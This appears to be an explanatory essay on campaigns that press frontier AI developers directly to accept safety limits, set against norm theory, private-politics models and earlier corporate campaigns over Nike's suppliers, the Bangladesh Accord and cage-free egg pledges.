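# Campaigns that press AI companies, rather than governments, to accept limits

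## How a campaign against a company works

Since 2023, campaign groups, researchers and some of the AI companies' own employees have pressed those companies directly to change their behaviour, alongside or instead of asking governments for laws. They target frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The campaigners have asked for public promises about safety, graded the companies against one another on scorecards, demanded that employees be free to criticise their employer, and publicly objected when a company broke a promise. Most of this campaigning is motivated by a fear that AI could do very great harm, up to human extinction, and a belief that the companies are building it less carefully than the danger warrants.

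These campaigns use methods older than the AI industry. The anti-sweatshop movement used them against clothing brands, and environmental groups have used them against oil, timber and soft-drink companies for decades. Political scientists have studied how new ideas of proper conduct spread, and economists have studied when it is in a company's interest to give in to activists. AI adds a complication because the companies are racing each other, so any one of them may gain by ignoring a restraint the others accept.

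### Norms, laws, policies and pledges

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave. People criticize those who break it, even when they agree that no law was broken. One example is the practice of publishing a safety report with each new AI model. In this report, called a model card or system card, developers describe the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the risks they found.

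A legislature can require AI companies by law to publish a report, and a company that fails to publish then faces a regulator or a court. A company can also adopt publication as an internal policy, which management may drop at any time without owing outsiders an explanation. If the company announces that it will publish, though no law requires it to, it has made a pledge (or voluntary commitment), and outsiders can accuse it of breaking its word if it doesn't. A norm also covers companies that never promised anything. Where the norm exists, employees, journalists and researchers at rival firms will say that any developer that skips the report ought to have published one.

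Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they look for evidence of norms in the excuses people make for breaking them. For example, the United States felt it had to explain why it went on using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. By the same test, a developer that releases a model without a safety report and then says the release was only a preview has conceded that people expect a report. Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish between whether a norm exists and whether actors obey it. This distinction matters for judging campaigns, because campaigners may persuade everyone that companies ought to publish safety reports and still see the reports come out late or with little detail.

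### How norms spread

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account a norm passes through promotion, rapid adoption and habit (they call these emergence, cascade and internalization).

During promotion, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker deeply affected by his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. New norms always compete with existing ones, so their promoters sometimes have to behave badly by the standards of their time, as suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

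Rapid adoption begins once a critical mass of states has accepted a norm. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had done so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, governments acted without such pressure at home, which Finnemore and Sikkink attribute to a wish for legitimacy, conformity with other states, and esteem. They tentatively place the threshold at about a third of all states, and add that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the countries that make land mines. In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit that nobody debates any more and that professional training passes on to newcomers. Many norms never get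 that far. The temperance campaign shared many organisers with the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery, but it did not reach the threshold.

All of this concerns states. Finnemore and Sikkink mention companies as targets only in a footnote, on activists who lobbied McDonald's over its plastic sandwich boxes. If only six companies compete, a third of them is two, which is hardly enough to start a bandwagon. Nearly every frontier developer is also critical, because one that refuses may build the model that the others have agreed to hold back. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States stayed out of the treaty, but it is much less clear that a norm of cautious AI development could spread without the largest developer. A developer that delays a model for further tests may also lose customers to one that does not wait, a commercial risk that governments did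 not face when they gave women the vote.

Some differences help the campaigners. They have fewer people to persuade, and employees who move between the companies take their opinions with them. Alberto Romero's *The Singularity Paradox* lists several such moves, including those of a well-known researcher who went from OpenAI to Anthropic and a specialist in catastrophic risk who went the other way. If a professional view of what a decent AI company does ever becomes habit, it will probably spread partly through these moves, much as doctors' values spread through medical training.

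### Private politics

Norm research explains why companies might come to see a practice as proper, but it is less useful for explaining why a company gives in before it is convinced. The concept of private politics helps explain such cases. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, defines it as conflict, and the settlement of conflict, without reliance on the law or government. Public politics, by contrast, runs through legislatures, agencies and courts.

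Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, reduce a campaign to a demand, a reward if the company meets it and a harm if the company refuses. Write π₀ for the company's profit if it carries on as before, π₁ for its profit if it meets the demand, r for the value of the reward and h for the size of the harm. A company that looks only to its profits gives in when

π₁ + r ≥ π₀ − h.

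In a hypothetical case where meeting the demand would cost $10 million and the activists' public praise is worth $2 million, the company concedes if it expects the campaign to do at least $8 million of damage. Other companies refuse on principle, however much damage they expect, so the activists must also guess p, the probability that their target is the kind that responds to pressure.

Activists have to deliver the promised reward only if the company concedes, and carry out the threatened harm only if it refuses. The likelier a company is to concede, the less likely they are to have to carry out the threat, so a responsive company faces both a larger demand and a larger threat. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, if rewarding and harming are equally costly to the activists, a company with an even chance of conceding faces a reward and a threat of the same size. At an 80% chance, the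 threat is four times the reward. Applied to AI, the model predicts that the developer most open to safety arguments will attract the heaviest pressure, at least from activists who choose their targets this way.

Activists usually pick one company even when they want to change a whole industry. Drivers can switch brands of petrol more easily than they can stop buying it, and other companies may change early to avoid becoming the next target. A company that has given in is at a disadvantage to its rivals, so it has a reason to persuade them to accept the same demands. After the American bank Citigroup accepted the demands of the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, its chief executive offered to call the next two banks on the group's list and urge them to follow.

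The evidence on how often such campaigns work is poor. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, thinks complete data would probably show that most boycotts fail, and he thinks people remember the successes. He also thinks counting boycotts misses much of the effect of campaigns, because companies change their practices to avoid becoming targets. Lowe's, a home improvement chain, agreed to the Rainforest Action Network's demands before the group had run any advertisements.

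### Four sources of pressure

Customers are the most visible source of pressure. In 1995 Greenpeace fought Shell UK's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a 14,500-ton oil storage installation, in the North Sea. In June, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30%, and Shell abandoned the plan. Baron attributes Shell's vulnerability to its public brand and the ease of filling up elsewhere. Jesse Jackson's 1982 campaign against the brewer Anheuser-Busch also targeted a product that customers could easily replace, but the company could point to its record of employing and buying from minorities, and Jackson backed down.

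A chatbot subscriber can switch companies about as easily as a driver can switch petrol brands. Businesses that have built software around one company's model, and government agencies with long contracts, can't switch as quickly, though each is worth far more to the developer. A campaign can reduce a company's revenue and damage its brand, and activists often find the brand the better target. The Rainforest Action Network avoids the word "boycott" because it found lost sales too hard to demonstrate. When a firm has no public brand, the group targets the firm's customers instead. A campaign against an AI developer could likewise press a bank or a retailer that buys its models.

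Employees of frontier AI developers can hurt their companies more than most employees can, because their skills are so scarce. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that members can respond when an organisation goes wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. An organisation may not learn why a member left, while managers who hear an objection can ignore it unless they believe the objector might leave. Hirschman also observed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company therefore leaves its decisions to colleagues who are less worried about safety.

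Some employees resign and criticize the company publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and posted an accusation that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Romero reported a day later that the post had drawn 140 million views. Objecting from inside is also risky. That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the three believe that they lost their jobs for safety advocacy and that the company's stated reasons were pretexts. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information, and that it fired no one for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, employees deciding whether to speak now have the case in mind. Staff pressure hurts a company by slowing hiring, causing departures, and taking up managers' time in quarrels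 with people they cannot easily replace.

Investors matter because training a frontier model takes a lot of money. Baron and Diermeier note that a campaign can raise a company's cost of capital merely by creating uncertainty about its future. Shareholders of a listed company, such as Google's parent, can also file resolutions. Activists did so at the oil company BP, where their proposal to phase out oil and gas won only 7% of the vote but drew considerable publicity. Large backers of a developer can set conditions in private. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made funding for OpenAI conditional on a change in the company's structure, but it did so for commercial reasons. Investors who expect to profit from rapid development are unlikely to support a campaign to slow it.

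Campaigners increase the threat of regulation by giving legislators and officials a scandal to act on. Germany's economics minister announced that his ministry would join the boycott of Shell. For a frontier developer, a new law can mean compliance costs, less control over when it releases a model, and rules that its critics helped write. A company that expects such a law may accept a milder limit early, hoping legislators will lose interest.

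### Why campaigners choose companies

Environmentalists have long argued for pressing companies directly because legislation is slow and corporate lobbyists can block it. Advocates of pressing AI companies add that only a handful of firms do frontier work, so a change at three or four of them covers much of the field.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the general argument for such campaigns in November 2026. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes resign, journalists to investigate, and experts to explain in public what a company has done wrong. He argues that events are moving so fast that there will often be no time to wait for a law, while public and expert outrage can arrive at once. He thinks this kind of pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it, because many people in the companies want to do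 the right thing and because managers fear that staff will come to see their employer as the villain, which would make it harder to keep and recruit them. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), published the same month, puts the number of technical experts able to pursue superintelligent AI at only a few thousand.

In the same piece, Wiblin writes that the general public, acting through governments that fear its judgement, could probably have a larger effect than the AI companies, and that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if it cared enough. He treats company campaigns as something to do quickly while that political will is missing. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has described company safety teams as probably the biggest force in making AI systems safe on a technical level. When Wiblin interviewed him, he took Shah to be unenthusiastic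 about firm commitments made under public pressure.

### Looking safe and being safe

Tyler Johnston, a campaigner who had worked on cage-free egg reform, raised a different objection in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. He feared that pressure would lead companies to work on looking better instead of being better. His example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies, an early form of safety framework. In a safety framework, a company publishes which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The campaign ran advertisements quoting AI executives who had admitted that the technology might end in catastrophe. Johnston thought that the executives' candour and the policies were both worth having, even if inadequate. He argued that if a company is punished for them, its executives will stop talking and its rivals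 will publish nothing. He pointed to animal welfare groups that publicly praised the restaurant chain Popeyes for a first commitment on chickens, though they did not think its supply chain was now free of abuse.

In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company gives in because doing so stops the harm from the campaign. If the campaign will continue either way, the harm doesn't affect the decision, and the company should concede only if the praise alone is worth more than the cost of the demand. Activists therefore have to be able to promise to end the campaign if the company concedes. A single group with one list of targets can do that, but the people pressing AI companies belong to many groups with different aims, and none of them can speak for the rest.

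Commenters on Johnston's post disputed it. One argued that the campaigners saw the companies as already in breach, because the companies were building something they themselves believed might be lethal, and that the public had a right to know. Another held that belligerent activists make moderate ones more acceptable, so one group should attack while another praises. Johnston agreed that extreme action on an issue can help moderate reform, but he did not accept that extreme attacks on the reform itself can. In his experience, campaigners who called cage-free eggs a scam had only strengthened the belief that the change was meaningless. The second commenter withdrew the objection. Johnston's evidence is one campaigner's experience in another industry, though the reasoning holds wherever a company can tell which of its actions brought the criticism.

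Campaigners can also turn a company's flattering image against it. In the late 1990s, BP presented itself as the oil company that took climate change seriously. Greenpeace used that image against it when BP sought to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, and in November 2002 BP left the lobbying group pressing to open the refuge. This worked because outsiders could see where BP wanted to drill. It is much harder for them to see how much care goes into an AI model. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, and resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, and that the problem lay in their culture, which specific rules or new laws could not fix. OpenAI had published the reports expected of it, but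 the person in charge of them still thought its conduct unacceptable.

### Pledges in place of laws

The other main worry is that a successful campaign removes the pressure for legislation. Baron and Diermeier observe that the limits companies accept under activist pressure can substitute for government regulation. A developer that already publishes safety reports can tell legislators that a statute would add only paperwork, but it can drop its own promise whenever it chooses, unlike a statutory requirement. A voluntary practice can also help legislation by giving legislators a tested model to copy. Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms usually need to enter formal rules and organisations before they spread widely, partly because the rules define what counts as a violation.

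A company may favour limits and still fight over who sets them, as a dispute over a draft federal bill showed in late 2026. Wiblin reported that Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer and says it wants regulation, had privately circulated a text that would bar American states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests. It would have undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary proved to one federal court that there was an imminent risk, and each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could have handled the matter better and blamed its communication. Wiblin acknowledged that a company with enemies in the Trump administration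 had reason not to give the federal executive wide discretion. Anthropic promised to rewrite the clauses on state powers. As Wiblin read its plans, states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches but still could not halt a model themselves.

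## Anti-sweatshop campaigns, from Nike to the Bangladesh Accord

Campaigners were pressing clothing and shoe brands over conditions in their suppliers' factories about thirty years before anyone pressed an AI company over safety. In the 1990s they got Nike and other brands to write codes of conduct and send inspectors to check that suppliers followed them. After a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, trade unions got dozens of clothing companies to sign a contract, the Bangladesh Accord. Researchers have measured what happened in the factories after both concessions, which is rare for campaigns against companies.

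### Nike and its suppliers

Nike's business depends on factories that belong to other companies. Its founder, Phil Knight, saw in the early 1960s that Japanese factories could make good running shoes more cheaply than American or German ones, and that a company could leave the manufacturing to them and spend its money on design and marketing. As Japanese costs rose, Nike moved its orders, and by 1982 Korea and Taiwan made 86% of its athletic shoes. Later it urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. By the mid-2000s more than 800 factories with over 600,000 workers made Nike products, while Nike itself employed about 24,000 people, according to Locke, Qin and Brause (2006), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*

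Critics had objected to conditions at these factories in the 1980s, but the scandals that hurt Nike came in the 1990s, when reporters and activists exposed underpayment in Indonesia, child labour in Cambodia and Pakistan, and bad working conditions in China and Vietnam. In 1996 *Life* magazine printed a photograph of a Pakistani boy stitching a football with Nike's logo on it.

Nike's managers at first refused any responsibility, saying the workers were not Nike employees. In 1992, Nike wrote a code of conduct with basic labour, environmental and safety standards, which every supplier has to sign and post in its factory. By adopting the code, Nike accepted the norm that a brand is responsible for factories it doesn't own.

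The code did not end the criticism. Knight told the National Press Club in May 1998 that Nike's product "has become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". That year Nike raised the minimum age to 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere, and began requiring its shoe suppliers to meet American standards for indoor air.

Outsiders also asked who would check compliance. Brands and suppliers usually pay the auditors, who want repeat business and so have a reason to go easy on factories. In 1997 a scandal over the accounting firm Ernst & Young's audit of a Nike supplier in Vietnam made this conflict of interest public.

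### Students and the two monitors

Students could press brands in a way ordinary shoppers could not, because American universities license their names and logos to clothing companies. A university can end a large contract with a single decision, and students can pressure the administrator who makes it. In the late 1990s, students on several campuses occupied administrators' offices to demand that clothing with the university's name come from factories that treated workers decently. Many of them belonged to United Students Against Sweatshops, founded in 1998.

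The universities then had to choose a monitor. The Fair Labor Association grew out of a group of companies and advocacy organisations that the Clinton administration brought together in 1996, and companies sit on its board with universities and non-profit groups. It supervises outside monitors, who make unannounced visits to factories. Student activists and their allies thought companies should have no part in judging their own suppliers, so in 2000 they launched the Worker Rights Consortium, which has no companies on its board. When the University of Oregon, where Knight had studied, joined the Consortium that spring, he withdrew a large gift he had planned to make to the university.

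The Consortium argues that monitoring works only if it is completely independent of brands and factories. The Association's advantage is that its member brands have agreed to let inspectors into their suppliers' plants, whereas an outside body would have to fight for access. But the Association inspected only about 5% of Nike's suppliers each year, so a typical factory could expect a visit once in twenty years. It also published its reports without naming the factories, so a student or journalist could not connect a bad report to a particular plant.

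The student campaigns lasted well beyond the 1990s. In 2011 the PT Kizone factory in Indonesia, which had made clothes for Nike, Adidas and the Dallas Cowboys football team, closed and left 2,700 workers without jobs. *The Rise and Fall of Adidas*, an account by the activist Kumar, describes the dispute that followed over legally required severance pay. Several American universities ended their contracts with Adidas, and the company settled with the workers in April 2013.

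### Wages and jobs in Indonesia

Economists' best measurements of how the 1990s campaigns affected workers' pay come from Indonesia. The campaigns' effect there is hard to isolate because the American government was pressing Indonesia at the same time, threatening to withdraw tariff privileges on which nearly a quarter of Indonesia's exports to the United States depended. The Indonesian government responded by raising the minimum wage, which doubled in real terms, and by pushing exporters in particular to pay it. Simply comparing pay at Nike's suppliers before and after the campaigns would therefore attribute to activists raises that the government caused.

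Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, compared two groups of factories, all of which exported or had foreign owners. Activists had targeted the regions or industries of only one group. The minimum wage applied to both, so any extra wage growth in the targeted group probably came from the campaigns. The comparison may understate the effect, since activists perhaps also helped bring about the American government's pressure.

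Indonesian employers often ignored the minimum wage. About three-quarters of factories paid their production workers more than the minimum in the mid-1980s, and only about half did in 1999. In *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), an earlier version of the study, Harrison and Scorse start from an older economic model of whether an employer obeys such a law. Write π₀ for the factory's profit if it goes on paying the old wage, π₁ for its profit at the higher wage, μ for the probability of detection and F for the penalty. An employer who gets caught has to pay both the penalty and the higher wage, so a profit-seeking employer breaks the law when

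(1 − μ)(π₀ − π₁) > μF.

If the higher wage would cut profit by $1 million and the penalty is $3 million, the employer disobeys as long as the chance of detection is below one in four. In Harrison and Scorse's view, a factory faces a similar choice when activists threaten it with bad publicity. A campaign can increase the penalty by attaching a famous name to the abuse, and the chance of detection by sending people to look. Between 1990 and 1999, the number of articles about sweatshops in major newspapers rose by more than 400%.

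In the 2004 version, real wages for unskilled workers in textile, clothing and shoe factories that exported or had foreign owners grew 10 to 20% more than in comparable factories in other industries. Including the minimum wage increase, real wages at the targeted plants rose by as much as 50%. In the published article, Harrison and Scorse again found large wage gains, but also found that profits and investment fell and smaller plants became more likely to close. They found no significant effect on employment.

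Critics of anti-sweatshop campaigns had predicted that higher wages would put poor workers out of work. Harrison and Scorse found that the minimum wage did reduce unskilled employment, by up to 10 percentage points, but they found no such losses from the activism. Good timing may partly explain this. Their companion article, *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005), notes that demand for textiles, shoes and clothing was growing strongly, and that foreign and exporting firms added jobs on balance despite rising labour costs. The exported share of Indonesia's manufacturing output doubled between 1990 and 1996. Campaigns in a shrinking industry might well have led to job losses, and smaller plants closed even during the boom.

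### What Nike's own audits showed

Campaigners demanded more than higher wages. Codes of conduct also covered hours, safety, harassment and the handling of complaints, and by 2003 there were over a thousand of them. Nike gave Locke and colleagues the results of its own factory inspections so they could test whether inspecting a factory against a code improved it.

Nike's most thorough inspection took about 48 hours, spread over several days. Nike's staff checked more than 80 items and scored the factory out of 100 for compliance with the code. Across 575 factories the average score was 65, and scores ranged from 20 to 90. Factories in the Americas averaged 77 and those in South Asia 58. Scores were higher in countries where people trusted the courts and obeyed the law, which suggests that private inspectors had the most success where public inspectors were already enforcing some of the rules.

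Nike inspected 117 of these factories a second time, and their average score rose from 64 to 70. Nike also gave each supplier a grade from A to D, which local compliance managers based on everything they knew about the factory. These grades did not show the same improvement. Locke and colleagues compared the first and latest grades of 763 factories and found that 42% had kept the same grade, 36% had fallen and 22% had risen.

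Nike's staff produced both measures, but the two may have disagreed because the scored inspection relied heavily on documents and company records, while the grade reflected the local manager's opinion of how the factory's management behaved. Some compliance managers told Locke and colleagues that suppliers were learning to pass the inspection by preparing their paperwork better and perhaps coaching workers on what to say. If so, scores rose partly because suppliers got better at being inspected.

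Locke and colleagues concluded that monitoring alone achieved little, even though Nike had 90 compliance staff in 21 countries and had spent millions of dollars. The results are unflattering even though the data came from Nike, which might be expected to bias them in its favor. The data cover only one company, but people at other brands and monitoring bodies told the researchers that Nike's experience was typical.

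Locke and colleagues also found that factories had higher scores for working conditions when Nike's production and purchasing staff visited them often, even with visits by the compliance staff left out. In interviews, they learned that these visitors were helping some suppliers improve quality and organise production. A factory that schedules its work well needs less overtime, and one that has trained its workers does not want to lose them to a competitor. The visits may not have caused all of the difference, because Nike's staff may have preferred to work with suppliers that were already well run.

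A supplier's willingness to improve also depends on whether buyers reward it for doing so. In *Does Compliance Pay*, Distelhorst and Locke found that factories that complied with social standards received about 4% more orders on average, mainly in clothing. That is a modest reward for a supplier with thin margins whose competitors ignore the standards.

### Rana Plaza and a contract in place of a code

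On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed, killing 1,138 garment workers and injuring about 2,500 others. The owners had a permit for a commercial building and had illegally converted it to hold more factory units. Months earlier, a fire at the Tazreen factory had killed about 120 workers. Bangladesh had fire and building laws, but its inspectors announced their visits in advance and had up to three years to return to a factory after finding violations.

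The brands' own codes had not prevented the disaster either, so campaigners and unions now asked for commitments that brands could not quietly neglect. On 13 May, less than three weeks after the collapse, the first companies signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Claims Journal (2013) reported that by July about 70 retailers, including H&M and Zara's owner Inditex, had joined and promised to have their suppliers' factories inspected within nine months.

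The Accord was a five-year contract with unions, so brands could not rewrite it alone as they could their own codes of conduct. A union that thought a brand had broken the contract could complain to a steering committee, which had equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair supplied by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the result. Unions used this process in 2016 to bring cases against two brands, and both settled, one for $2.3 million.

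The brands had to disclose which factories supplied them, and engineers who worked for the Accord rather than the brands inspected those factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers. The Accord published each report with its list of repairs and deadlines. The Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the campaign groups that signed the Accord as witnesses, says in *The Accord on Safety* that brands and suppliers also had to keep paying workers while a factory was shut for repairs. Bangladesh had too few qualified engineers, so the inspections began with engineers from the United States, Korea and Taiwan. The Nation's *This Is How You Make Garment Factories Safer* reported that the Accord was hiring 25 Bangladeshi engineers for a permanent staff in Dhaka that would cover more than 1,500 factories.

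American companies mostly declined to sign the Accord. Almost 30 brands and retailers, including Gap, Sears and VF, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance had much the same stated aims as the Accord and also sent inspectors, but no union was a party to it. In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) describe its binding commitments, including those on paying for repairs, as more limited than the Accord's.

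On repairs alone, the schemes reported similar results. The Clean Clothes Campaign says that the Accord's engineers identified more than 100,000 hazards and that factories had fixed 89% of them. The Alliance claimed 93% in its final report, summarised in Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. Both figures come from interested parties, and they don't show that the Alliance did better. It had removed 178 factories from its list for making too little progress (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Bangladesh*, 2018), which raises the average of the rest. Still, the Alliance's members got 428 factories to finish every repair on their original lists, under a weaker agreement than the Accord.

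The two schemes differed more in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed in December 2018, and its members hired a local company to keep checking their suppliers. The Accord's signatories renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023 and have extended it to Pakistan. The organisation, now called the International Accord, says the current Bangladesh agreement is still legally binding. In 2018 the Accord's signatories promised to hand inspections over to the government once a credible national regulator existed.

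### What happened to the workers

In focus groups in 2017, many workers described wider exit staircases and new safety committees, and some said they now felt able to speak up about a crack in a wall. The Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018) also found that workers reported better conditions.

Economists disagree about what happened to pay and jobs, and the answer depends on which workers are compared. Bossavie and colleagues used six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey, from 2003 to 2016. Their 2020 draft compared garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in other industries whose wages and conditions had followed the same path before the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose at first but had fallen by about a fifth three years later. One explanation they offered was that employers had recovered the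 cost of better conditions by paying women less.

The published version, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (2023), uses a different comparison and reaches a different result on wages. It compares garment workers with other workers, in the districts that contain nearly all the export factories and in other districts, before and after the collapse. This triple-difference design removes changes that affected all workers in the garment districts and changes that affected garment workers everywhere. It finds that conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10%. The published estimate deserves more weight because it had to pass review, but the wage finding is not firm, since its direction changes with the comparison group. The improvement in conditions appears in both versions.

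Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, give the most unfavourable account. They estimate that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017, than it would have had without the disaster. This does not mean that more than a quarter of the workers lost their jobs. Bossavie and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in total garment employment after 2013. Employment had grown by about 15% a year since the early 1980s, so a slowdown alone would soon have put the industry far below its earlier path.

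Job losses would still do real harm, because garment work has been an important way out of poverty for Bangladeshi women. It is harder to say how much of that harm to blame on the campaign, because the government raised the industry's minimum wage in December 2013, after workers' protests, and the deaths themselves may have made buyers wary of Bangladesh. The fall in the number of factories is clearer and was partly intended, since some of those that closed were unsafe.

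### Where the pressure reached

The campaigns worked best against well-known brands. Shoppers knew Nike, and the photograph of the boy with the football needed no explanation. After Rana Plaza, activists searched the rubble for clothing labels to show which brands had bought from the factories inside. Factories that supplied no well-known brand, or supplied one only indirectly, were much harder to reach. Large factories in Bangladesh often passed work to small subcontractors in buildings not designed for industry. NYU Stern (2017) counted more than 7,100 factories producing for export. The Accord and the Alliance covered 2,256 of them, which employed about 63% of the workers. Industry experts generally think conditions are worse in the subcontractors' factories.

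The suppliers also paid for most of the repairs, though the brands had signed the agreements. The brands kept pressing for lower prices. Some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the expense, and others closed.

It also mattered that the Accord's demands were easy to check. An engineer can measure a staircase or test whether a fire door opens, and a second engineer will get the same result. Nike's inspectors had to judge overtime and harassment largely from the factories' own records, which suppliers learned how to present. Freedom to organise is even harder to inspect, because if workers are too frightened to form a union, an inspector may find no complaint and no broken rule. The 2013 Accord gave global unions power over the brands, but it was a contract about fire and building safety, and workers in each factory still had to win recognition for their own union.

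Both schemes tried to give workers some say through safety committees of workers and managers. Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete* reported that these committees were operating in 181 factories at the end of the Alliance's five years, fewer than half the number that had finished their repairs.

Bangladeshi law already required factory safety committees, and Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested what happens when buyers enforce the requirement. She worked with 29 clothing companies and the Alliance in a randomised experiment on 84 factories. Enforcement improved compliance, safety and workers' voice without reducing wages, employment or productivity. The gains were largest in factories that already had good managers. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

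## Company pledges on eggs, chemicals and bank lending

A union that thought a clothing brand had broken the Bangladesh Accord could take the brand to arbitration. Most company pledges give outsiders no such right, so whether a company keeps its pledge depends on the pressure it faces to do so. Food companies have kept most of their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and animal welfare groups monitored them throughout. American chemical companies adopted a safety code after the Bhopal disaster, but in its first years the companies bound by the code cut their toxic emissions no faster than the rest of the industry. An alliance of banks that promised to align their lending with climate targets closed after four years.

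### Cage-free eggs

Millions of laying hens live in wire cages that give each bird less room than a sheet of paper, according to *Tell Corporate Execs*, a petition page from The Humane League, an American animal protection group. Campaigners mostly press the restaurants, retailers and food makers that buy eggs, because farmers seldom replace their cages until large customers insist. The campaigns began in the 1990s, but companies made most of their pledges in 2015 or later. A company typically promises to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain year, often 2025.

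The campaign groups are permanent organisations that return to the same companies year after year. They begin with private meetings, where they ask for a public pledge with a deadline. If the company refuses, they turn to protests, shareholder resolutions and press coverage, or press its suppliers and business partners. Once a company makes a pledge, the groups check its progress through published figures, suppliers and outside audits, and issue report cards showing which companies are behind. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review by a research group that serves animal advocates, gives the example of Ahold Delhaize, the fourth-largest grocery chain in the United States. After the company postponed its 2025 deadline, campaigners publicly targeted it, and it committed to a new deadline of 2032.

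Sarfas (2025) reported for The Humane League, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before. But more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, were due in 2025. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due in 2025 or earlier.

Part of the trouble was that many companies had chosen a deadline under pressure, or copied a common one, without working out how long the change would take. The leading American restaurant and convenience store chains that kept their pledges took about six and a half years on average. Companies that are late often blame short supply or high prices. Advocates answer that large buyers have had years to create the supply themselves.

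The 64% is a share of pledges, so a small chain's promise counts as much as a supermarket's. When Betts (2025) announced the earlier figure on a forum, in *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, a commenter objected that it would overstate progress if the largest egg buyers were lagging. That is a real concern in the United States, where grocers sell more than half of the eggs. *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*, from Humane World for Animals, records that Kroger, one of the largest grocers, missed its 2025 deadline. The rate can also understate progress. A pledge counts as fulfilled only when the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free, so a company that has reached 90% counts the same as one that has done nothing.

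A worldwide rate also hides large differences between countries. In October 2026 campaigners gathered in Bangkok to name ten international companies that had promised to go cage-free everywhere by 2025 and had not confirmed doing so in Asia. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), the campaign's press release on LiveNews.co.nz, cites the companies' own reports. The hotel group IHG said that 99.2% of its American hotels met its pledge in 2025, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. Unilever reported 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but 7% in Asia and Oceania, where its latest figure was for 2023. It has said it will end its worldwide commitment.

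Costco and Walmart show the same pattern in North America. Mercy For Animals' *Ten Years After Their Promises, Canada's Biggest Food Companies Are Still Failing* (2026) puts Costco at 85% in the United States and 22.6% in Canada, and Walmart at 27% and 9%. Much of Canada's egg industry has moved to "enriched" cages, which give a hen about 20% more space and a perch. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists three American food makers, among them Land O'Lakes, that removed their cage-free policy and stopped reporting.

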